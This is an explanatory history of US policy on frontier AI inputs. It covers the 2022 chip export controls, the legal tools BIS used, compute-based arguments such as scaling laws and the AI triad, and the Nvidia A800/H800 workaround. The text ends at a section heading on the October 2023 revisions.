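# Chips, export controls and training-run security in US policy on frontier AI, 2018 to 2026

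## Chips, training runs and the law behind export controls

From 2022 to early 2026, the United States government tried to influence frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, mainly through its inputs. Officials restricted who could buy advanced chips, for a time required companies to report their largest training runs, and pressed developers to protect finished models against theft. The chip restrictions were the main measure and are still in force. They grew out of a wider tightening of controls on semiconductor exports to China, which the Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), dates from 2018. In June 2026 officials applied export control law to released models, and in November 2026 they extended the chip controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

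The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does most of the work of writing and enforcing export controls. Its basic tool is the license requirement, a duty to get BIS's permission before exporting. Where the rules set a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses the license.

Most of the law behind export controls is older than large language models. Its drafters had in mind machine tools, missile parts and encryption software, which somebody ships or sends to somebody else. With an AI model, though, the law that applies depends on the stage: the hardware, the computation that trains the model, the resulting file, or the service that people use remotely.

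### How a company makes a frontier model

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a good worked example because Meta published the figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest version has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia sells for AI work. A GPU does many simple arithmetic operations at once, which suits neural networks because nearly all of their work is multiplication and addition. Each server holds eight GPUs, and links of 400 gigabits per second connect the servers. The links matter almost as much as the chips, because a model this large has to be split across many GPUs that constantly exchange results.

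The training run is the long computation that produces a model on this hardware. In pre-training, the software feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), the model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. In post-training, the developer tunes the model on examples and human preferences until it follows instructions and behaves like an assistant. Meta also added its safety measures at this stage.

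A training run produces model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. At two bytes per number, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

After training a model, most frontier developers keep its weights in data centers they own or rent and sell access over the internet. Customers send text and receive the model's text in return, but they don't receive the weights. Meta instead put the Llama weights online for download. Serving customers also takes chips, often a great many, so chip buyers still need hardware after training ends.

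### Counting the operations in a training run

Policymakers who wanted to single out the biggest training runs needed a measure of size. The usual one is the total number of operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A standard approximation gives it from two numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more. For Llama 3.1:

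6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That matches the total Meta published. The rule also works for an older model, OpenAI's GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 operations, and the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23. Llama 3.1 therefore took about 120 times as much computation as GPT-3.

With 16,384 GPUs running, Meta measured about 400 trillion useful operations per second from each, or about 41 percent of the chip's theoretical peak. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days without interruption. But Meta's engineers traced 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. Such failures would be harder to deal with in a country that cannot buy replacement chips.

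A developer knows a training run's operation count in advance, so a company that has to report runs above some threshold can tell beforehand whether its run will cross it. Meta's engineers, for example, set a computing budget, trained small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, and extrapolated from the results to find the best size for the large run. They arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta then built.

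The count also has a weakness, which is that two models with equally large files can have very different totals. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters is used for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that applies the same formula to a list of openly available models, counts only the active parameters of these models. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. That makes about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion would give a total thirty times larger, above that of Llama 3.1, but the lower number is correct for the arithmetic done. The formula, applied to pre-training, also leaves out post-training, abandoned experiments and all later use by customers.

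### Who makes the hardware

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the processors using software from a few suppliers, such as the American company Cadence. The chip designers own no factories for these chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. TSMC in Taiwan has made most of the most advanced ones.

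The foundry in turn depends on imported machines. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto silicon with light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. ASML also leads Japan's Nikon and Canon in the previous generation of machines, which uses deep ultraviolet light. American and Japanese companies, including Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, supply much of the equipment that deposits and etches the chip's layers.

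A processor also needs a fast supply of data to run without delays. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this through stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Each H100 in Meta's cluster had 80 gigabytes of HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of the world's supply, and Micron of the United States makes much less. Manufacturers then join the processor and memory in a step called packaging, test the packaged chips and assemble them into servers.

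This division of labor gives Washington leverage but also limits it. Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on American design and software, but the chip itself may never enter the United States, and the key lithography machines are Dutch. The United States therefore needed either cooperation from allies or rules that reach goods made abroad, and it used both. A footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* records that Japan put advanced lithography and other chipmaking equipment on its own control list for all regions in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. These dates matter because US rules cover some foreign-made chipmaking equipment if it contains any amount of controlled American content and is bound for advanced chip production, unless the country it ships from already has it on its own list. In that case, the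 ally decides whether to allow the export.

### The legal tools

The legal basis for the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the Commerce Department permanent power to control exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Before then, the department ran much of the system under emergency powers because the older export statute had lapsed. The act also allows officials from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to investigate abroad, demand information there, check a buyer before granting a license, and verify afterwards where the goods went.

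BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, is of US origin anywhere in the world, or is foreign-made and contains more than a set share of controlled US content, generally 25 percent by value and 10 percent for a few embargoed destinations. This gives BIS jurisdiction over the item but does not by itself mean that anyone needs a license. Other parts of the regulations determine whether a license is required for a particular item, destination and buyer.

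The regulations can apply to people as well as goods. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the chip controls, BIS told "U.S. persons" they needed a license for specific activities supporting the development or production of certain chips in China.

The main exclusion from the EAR is for published technology and software, meaning anything its owner has made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for instance by posting it on the internet. Encryption software and firearm blueprints have special rules. A developer that posts model weights online for anyone on those terms puts them outside BIS's ordinary authority, regardless of how many operations were used to train them.

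For everything else, the starting point is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the export control classification number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished goods and components. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. BIS decides which chips to control mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. In January 2025 it added 4E091 for the weights of the largest closed models, where E stands for technology. How an export is treated depends on the destination as well as the code. The regulations sort countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo.

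The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to supply them, often even with items that would otherwise not require one. Huawei is the best-known case. A weakness of the list is that it covers only the entities it names. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, reportedly transferring research teams and design capabilities with it. BIS did not list Honor, so American firms could deal with it again. In September 2025 BIS tried to close the gap by extending listings to companies at least half owned by listed entities, but it suspended the change that November.

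The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some items made in foreign factories. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a legal commentary on the December 2024 revisions, explains that the rule covers items made entirely outside the United States, with no American content, that never pass through the country, as long as they were produced with American technology, software or equipment. For example, an AI chip made in Taiwan is subject to the EAR if it meets the description in 3A090 and if specified US technology or software was used to produce either the chip or an essential machine in the plant, including testing equipment. The chip's destination or recipient must also fall within the rule. BIS expanded the rule in 2020 to stop foundries anywhere from using US technology to make chips for Huawei. As of August 2026, the version for advanced AI chips covered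 every destination.

Many versions of the rule apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the destination or the buyer. BIS tells companies in its guidance to look into warning signs, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the knowledge standard limits a firm's liability for what its customers do.

A deemed export occurs when a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, even if nothing crosses a border. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing an engineer the file or discussing its contents is enough. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program. A related provision, which applies both in the United States and abroad, covers passwords and other access information. Anyone who shares them knowing that this will release controlled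 technology or software needs the same authorization that releasing it directly would require. Sending or storing encrypted files is not an export if the encryption runs end to end and meets federal standards, and the owner does not deliberately store the files in a D:5 country.

All of these rules take time to write and publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act much faster with an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that certain of its sales now require a license. For foreign-made items, BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. It can withdraw these requirements just as quickly. In 2025 BIS informed makers of chip design software that they needed licenses for sales to China, then dropped the requirement that July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

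The Defense Production Act, unlike export control law, can apply to a company that is entirely domestic and exports nothing. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. It also lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. The Biden administration used that power in October 2023 to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, about 2.6 times as many as Llama 3.1's training run used.

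The tools reach different parts of a model's life:

| Tool | Stage it can reach | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Chips and computers before training; closed weights while 4E091 was on the list | Published weights |
| Entity List | Chips, equipment and software on their way to a named organization | Affiliates and new firms that BIS has not listed |
| Foreign direct product rule | Foreign-made chips, memory and chipmaking equipment; for a time, weights trained abroad on controlled chips | Goods made without US technology |
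| Deemed export rule | Chip designs, source code and unpublished technology during development | Published work and object code |
| Is-informed letter | Any stage at which the regulations already give BIS jurisdiction | Companies that have not received one |
| Defense Production Act | The training run, including plans for it and facts about how the developer guards the result | Information: reporting does not halt a run |

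The control on weights was short-lived. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed both 4E091 and the matching direct product rule, and BIS had said well before then that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule that created them.

Renting is a harder gap to close. Controls on shipping chips to China do not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in, say, Malaysia, because the company receives no hardware. This kind of remote access stayed largely unrestricted until the November 2026 rule. That rule can require a new authorization for chips already installed in a foreign data center if the operator starts to serve restricted customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

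### Denying chips, watching runs, guarding weights

The US measures often grouped together as "compute policy" had different targets and can fail independently. Export controls on chips target foreign developers, especially Chinese ones, before they train anything. These controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act and need the cooperation of foreign foundries and allied governments. Smuggling, stockpiles, rented chips and locally made substitutes all weaken them. The measure of their success is what Chinese companies could still build.

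Monitoring training runs is aimed at developers in the United States and takes nothing away from them. Developers tell officials that a large model is coming and what they have learned about it, and the value of these reports depends on whether anyone in government can act on them. The number of operations determines which training runs are covered, so the weaknesses of that measure apply here too.

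Most of the work of guarding a model's finished weights falls to the company that holds them. It has to control who has access, design a secure network, and make sure an insider couldn't copy 810 gigabytes unnoticed. Export law can forbid the company to send the weights to China, but a license requirement won't stop a thief. Theft would also undercut the chip controls, because a thief skips the 67 days of training on 16,000 GPUs and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

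## Why computing power was chosen as the lever, 2018 to 2022

The chip controls came out in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people outside the AI companies then expected models to keep improving just because developers trained them on more chips. A small group in the Biden White House did, including Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy. He recalled in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that some colleagues were completely convinced this would happen, while he thought it was a strong possibility but not guaranteed.

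The people who chose to control computing power based their view of where AI was heading on machine learning research. They believed Washington could decide who got the chips because of how the chip industry was structured and what they had seen in several years of disputes over Chinese technology companies.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to what went into training it. The error of a language model, known as its loss, measures how badly it predicts the next word. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed that this loss falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power they use. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, trace the idea back to earlier work at the Chinese company Baidu. The curve is a power law:

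loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

C is the number of operations in the training run, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b is 0.05, for example, a run ten times larger cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and cutting it by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase.

Progress on this curve is predictable, but it gets expensive quickly, and McGuire's case for the controls depended on that. He said a Chinese company with relatively few chips could still train a good model for a while, but each new generation would need many more chips than the last, so the controls would hurt more over time.

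On a fixed budget of operations, a bigger model has to learn from less text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected earlier estimates of the best balance between the two. They concluded that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text, so a developer could get a better model from the same chips. The correction changed the shape of the curves relating computing power to performance, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the returns to scale stayed strong.

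According to Sastry and colleagues, the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010, while GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more to buy more chips. This mattered for export policy because a government can block chip purchases much more easily than it can stop ideas from spreading.

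Some people saw gaps in the premise at the time. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but not what it can do. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, although other researchers attributed part of the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted that the computing power behind record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and called that trend unsustainable.

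The White House group answered these doubts by arguing that the controls would be worth having even if scaling stalled. The chips used for very powerful AI also serve other purposes, such as nuclear weapons work and code-breaking. Ben Buchanan, who became a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, that officials had cited uses like these to justify the controls before they got to very powerful AI.

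### The AI triad

Buchanan had worked out much of the argument before he joined the government. In July 2019 he told the Senate Banking Committee that a machine learning system needs an algorithm, relevant data and computing power. A year later he called these three a triad in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. He wrote that policymakers focused mostly on data and algorithms and treated computing power as a boring commodity.

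All three ingredients are necessary to a model, but he ranked computing power first as a lever because it gave the United States the most ability to hold China back. China had plenty of data and capable algorithm designers, so the United States could do little about either. But China imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of the chips produced there. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Catching up was also getting harder, since a new factory cost upward of $20 billion and that cost doubled about every four years.

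Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discussed hardware as a lever for policy. Specialists disagreed about which part of the hardware to control. Flynn's CSET brief, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), considered software, algorithms, data, chips and chipmaking equipment, and recommended strict new controls only on the equipment. General-purpose AI software was mostly free online already, and its owners wanted it to spread.

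Flynn thought that broad controls on AI chips would backfire unless equipment controls came first, because Chinese buyers would turn to domestic chipmakers and give them the money and experience to improve. He cited the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. By his account, export controls stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors for it, so its builders used locally designed ones. Less than a year and a half later, it was the fastest supercomputer in the world. Buchanan shared some of this worry and also thought equipment was the most promising target. In October 2022, BIS restricted chips and equipment at the same time, whereas Flynn had advised restricting equipment first.

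### Computing power against the alternatives

Sastry and colleagues published the fullest version of the case for computing power in February 2024. That was 16 months after the first chip controls, so their paper explains the reasoning but cannot have prompted the policy. They were also writing about AI governance in general, including safety rules and international agreements, and not only about denying chips to China. They compared the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on four properties:

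| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and some hold up better than others.

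A frontier training run is easier to detect than a dataset or a training program because it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection. But a satellite image of a data center doesn't show what its computers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power readings don't settle this either, since climate simulations and other heavy computing can look much the same. Export controls also have to catch chips in transit, and a few crates of servers are far easier to hide than a data center.

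**Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and no one else can use the computing time that one user takes. Published data and algorithms have neither feature. Anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and the original owner can't get them back. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Companies can keep unpublished data and methods secret, though, so rating algorithms "low" seems slightly too severe when data is rated "medium". The high rating for chips needs qualification under export controls, because the buyer gets the power to exclude others along with the chip. Ansari objects that chip controls depend on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing so.

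**Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and write legal limits in terms of speed, memory or the bandwidth between chips. They can count data too, but a trillion tokens of repetitive web pages are much less useful than a trillion tokens of good text. Algorithms have no obvious unit. Talent is even harder to measure, and Sastry and colleagues point out that even citation counts favor older researchers and vary between fields. Precise hardware measurements still don't show how capable a model will be, because that also depends on the algorithm, and algorithms keep getting more efficient.

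**Concentration.** In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of data center GPUs. No company supplies a comparable share of data. The last column has a high rating because few companies can produce a frontier model, but one leaked copy of the weights is enough to undo that concentration.

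The concentration of chip suppliers mattered most for American policy. Any government can count chips or look for data centers, but only one with influence over the suppliers can withhold chips. Concentration is also the property most likely to fade, because chip factories can spread to other countries and export controls give China a strong reason to build its own suppliers. Ansari argues that the window for governments to use this concentration is already narrowing.

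Sastry and colleagues also explain why they would not simply regulate how people use AI, as governments do with most products. A model takes far less computing power to run than to train, so officials would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release. A few models might also do great harm in a single use, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. Training happens once, in a place that is hard to hide, so officials have a better chance of intervening then.

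### ZTE, Huawei and the lithography machines

While researchers were making these arguments, the Trump administration was learning how much pressure it could apply through chips. It targeted telecommunications companies and chip factories, for reasons that had little to do with frontier AI.

The first case was ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying it after finding that it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended so heavily on American components that it stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump intervened, and in July the department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in escrow and new management. American and Chinese officials had both seen that cutting off American parts could bring a large Chinese company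 close to collapse, and the Chinese had also seen that a president might bargain such a ban away.

Huawei was harder to cut off. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei designed many of its own chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan, and American export law did not cover most of them. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed, if a foundry made them with American technology. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to those as well. TSMC could not run its factories without American tools, so it stopped supplying Huawei.

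McGuire describes the 2022 chip controls as a direct extension of this step. The Trump administration had used the rule to deny one company almost all advanced chips, and the Biden administration used it to deny a whole country certain types of chip. In between, BIS applied a version of the rule to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

In 2018 the Trump administration began pressing the Dutch government to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, and it succeeded. Buchanan priced the machine at $150 million. Flynn put ASML's output at a few dozen of these machines a year, too few to meet demand. One ally's decision could therefore hold back China's most advanced chipmaking for years. The machines were also a good target because they are large and very hard to copy.

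The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, brought chips and AI together in one strategy. Its goal was still a lead of a fixed size, and its final report, published in March 2021, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. The report also recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the lithography machines needed to make those chips.

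### The Sullivan speech

Buchanan, McGuire and a few like-minded colleagues joined the White House in 2021 and spent the next two years getting the controls through the government. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning behind them on September 16, 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the rule (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the government had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For some of them, such as advanced logic and memory chips, it would now seek "as large of a lead as possible."

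Suppose that chips double in performance with each generation. If the United States lets China buy chips two generations old, American buyers have chips four times as fast, and the gap stays at four because the limit rises with every new generation. If officials freeze the limit instead, the gap in imported chips grows to eight, then 16, then 32. China could narrow it only by making better chips itself, so an open-ended lead also requires controls on chipmaking equipment. Sullivan's approach therefore required stricter controls than the practice Flynn described in 2020, when officials usually granted licenses for equipment that made chips a generation or two behind the best.

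Sullivan also changed the kind of reason that could justify an export control. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, recounts the history in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022). During the Cold War, Western controls were partly meant to hold back the Soviet bloc as a whole. From the 1990s they focused on items with an identifiable link to weapons, such as components that could withstand radiation or worked at a military radar frequency. In 2018 Congress told agencies to look beyond such items to "emerging and foundational" technologies but did not define national security in this wider sense. Wolf thinks no administration clearly defined it until Sullivan's speech.

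Sullivan called these technologies "force multipliers" and included biotechnology and clean energy along with computing. The argument for restricting chips was that a modern military needs advanced computing, which depends on advanced chips, and that making those chips takes particular machines, software and expert help. On this reasoning, officials can restrict a product even when almost all its buyers are civilians. Wolf acknowledged that commercial uses of the newly controlled items were by far the most common.

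Russia's experience also encouraged Sullivan. He said the restrictions imposed that year had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and that export controls could therefore be a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries as well as a preventive tool. The comparison is limited, because denying chips to an army at war differs from slowing AI research in a country with a large chip industry.

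In practice the administration did not pursue the largest lead it could get. Buchanan favored very aggressive controls but accepted that Sullivan had to weigh other interests. He later wished the government had taken some steps sooner, including a limit on high-bandwidth memory. Officials described their policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence". *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says this meant restricting the most advanced chips while American companies went on selling China less advanced ones. That policy is hard to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead, because officials with that aim can always find a reason to restrict more technology.

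### The politics of controlling chips

Chip controls were also easier to adopt than rules for AI developers. The Export Control Reform Act already gave BIS the power it needed, so Congress didn't have to pass a new law. BIS could also move quickly. Wolf noted that BIS didn't use the act's provisions on emerging technologies, which require public comment, and that some of the October rule took effect immediately. He said officials may have feared that advance warning would let companies rush shipments to China.

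The chip controls directly restricted buyers in China. Nvidia and the equipment makers lost sales, but American AI developers could buy the same chips as before and had no new obligations. Controls on software or algorithms would have been much harder on those developers. Flynn warned that such controls would stop American researchers from sharing their work with foreign colleagues, in an industry where immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers. They would also damage the industry's relationship with Washington, which was already poor after Google pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program.

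These advantages help explain why the policy succeeded inside the government, but they don't show that officials chose chips in order to spare American developers. Looking back, Buchanan and McGuire both attribute the choice to the importance of computing power and to American leverage over its supply.

### Did officials choose what was easy to measure?

Gupta and Reddie offer a less flattering explanation, that officials chose computing power because it suited the methods export control agencies already used. Those agencies know how to write numerical limits, license shipments and inspect equipment, which works for chips but not for intentions or military uses. In their view, officials replaced the hard question of which AI systems help people do serious harm with the easy one of who has the most computing power. Since nobody had settled what harm the controls were meant to prevent, controlling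 computing power gradually became the goal in itself.

Using computing power as the lever misses some military uses of AI that don't need a frontier data center. Ukraine's military uses AI models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on small Nvidia devices roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 data center chip. Someone in China assembled a dataset for training a model to recognize radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

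Supporters of controls on computing power reply that an imperfect measure officials can enforce is better than an ideal one they can't. BIS cannot license intentions, and Flynn's review of the alternatives found most were useless or harmful to American companies. Sastry and colleagues accept that small, specialized models can be dangerous and say these models need other rules. They would exempt small-scale computing to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users.

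This reply is good if the goal is to keep China behind in large general-purpose models, because those models need a lot of chips. It is weaker if the goal is to stop China's military from using AI, and the October 2022 rule rested largely on military grounds. It also depends on the controls being enforced. Buchanan thought the best argument against the controls, one he said he never heard at the time, was that the government couldn't carry them out, because Chinese companies would use subsidiaries and BIS was "chronically underfunded". He rejected the conclusion and wanted to build up the agency instead.

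## The chip controls of October 2022 and their revisions to December 2024

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. It revised the rule in October 2023 and again in December 2024, partly because companies had found legal ways to continue sales that officials had meant to stop. Each time, the rule's effect depended on what BIS had chosen to measure.

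### The rule of October 7, 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started with finished chips and worked backwards through the supply chain. It created the control list entries 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Anyone sending either to China needed a license, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. In January 2023, BIS extended the controls to Macau.

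A Chinese company could also design such a chip itself and have a foreign foundry make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore required a license to send a design out of China if a company based there had developed it with certain US software. A foundry that worked from an unlicensed design could also break US law. But BIS left deemed exports out of the new chip requirement, so American chip design companies didn't need these licenses for Chinese engineers they employed in the United States.

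BIS restricted supplies for supercomputers separately. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. With a ten-foot ceiling, that is a room of about 4,200 square feet. The definition doesn't depend on the machine's purpose, so a dense AI cluster can qualify. Suppliers who knew their products were going into such a machine in China needed a license even for fairly ordinary parts, including some processors that performed only 8 trillion operations per second.

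The rule also blocked more foreign-made goods from reaching 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. These organizations included seven national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS pointed to two Tianhe supercomputers that China's National University of Defense Technology had built with American processors. The US government believed China used them for nuclear weapons work.

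China could replace the lost imports by making better chips at home, so BIS restricted chipmaking equipment too. Some advanced machines now needed a license for any buyer in China. For certain plants BIS went much further and required a license for anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, however ordinary, if the supplier knew it would help make chips there. These were plants that made any of the following:

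- logic chips (processors) at the 16/14-nanometer generation or better, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon;
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with features of 18 nanometers or less.

A supplier who didn't know what a plant made still needed a license to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology. BIS would normally refuse these licenses, but it said it would review applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries.

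The controls also targeted China's chipmaking equipment industry, which with enough foreign parts might in time have replaced American suppliers. BIS required a license for any item under its jurisdiction that would help develop or produce chipmaking machines, or their components, in China. A vacuum pump shipped to a Chinese maker of etching machines, for example, could need a license.

For some foreign goods that US law did not reach, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead regulated the people who handled them. "U.S. persons", including American citizens wherever they worked, needed a license to ship, service or help deliver such goods for an advanced plant in China. An American engineer at a Dutch equipment company, for example, needed a license to service one of its machines at a restricted plant. BIS later clarified that the requirement did not cover clerical work. One commenter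 warned that engineers might take Chinese money to give up their US nationality, then return to their American spouses after retiring. BIS answered that it had no authority over immigration, but cautioned anyone considering this not to assume they could return.

The equipment controls took effect on October 7, 2022, the limits on US persons on October 12 and the chip controls on October 21. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected about 1,700 more license applications a year, nearly all of them for chips. Companies complained about the short notice. BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

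### The stated purposes

BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernization, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of its own citizens. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It added that AI surveillance tools let the Chinese government track people without regard for basic human rights.

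BIS restricted the chips for every buyer in China, although these reasons, taken literally, apply only to the army, the weapons laboratories and the police. When it explained the limits on US persons, it argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which links civilian industry to the armed forces, makes it hard to know where a product will end up. If officials can't tell military buyers from civilian ones, they can be sure of stopping the military buyers only by refusing both.

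The official purpose of slowing China's frontier AI was therefore military. BIS said in the 2022 rule that it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses contrary to American interests. Six days later, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the agency told a public briefing that the controls reflected the policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase from Jake Sullivan's speech. A year later BIS explicitly linked AI models to military uses, writing that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons. It named "large dual-use AI foundation models" as a particular problem.

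This reasoning depends on the forecast that the most capable general models will also matter most to an army. Denying chips to a nuclear weapons laboratory can be justified without that forecast, so someone could accept that part of the rule and still doubt that a Chinese chatbot company should be denied H100s.

### The first chip test and the A800

In 2022 BIS treated a chip as advanced, and covered by 3A090, only if it met two conditions. The chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting ordinary memory.

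BIS evidently had Nvidia's A100 in mind. That chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's link to other GPUs runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit. The newer H100 was well over both the performance and link-speed limits, with a score of about 15,800 and a link of 900 gigabytes per second.

BIS had some reason to measure the link between chips, since GPUs that train a large model together spend time waiting if they can't exchange results fast enough. It could leave a powerful chip with a slow link uncontrolled, on the theory that the chip would be a bad choice for training large models.

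Nvidia's A800 was an A100 with its chip-to-chip link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a similarly modified H100. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gives the H800's link speed as 300 gigabytes per second, while other published specifications give 400. Either speed is below the limit of 600. Both chips matched the originals' 16-bit processing power, and Nvidia shipped them to China without needing a license.

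The slower link put Chinese developers at some disadvantage, but engineers can write their software to send less data between chips, or to send it while the processors are busy with other work. BIS concluded that chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSIS thinks BIS had put too much weight on link speed, which manufacturers could also understate or leave adjustable after the sale. The mistake was clear from the H800, which could legally be exported to China even though its processing power was more than three times the control threshold.

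### The October 2023 repair

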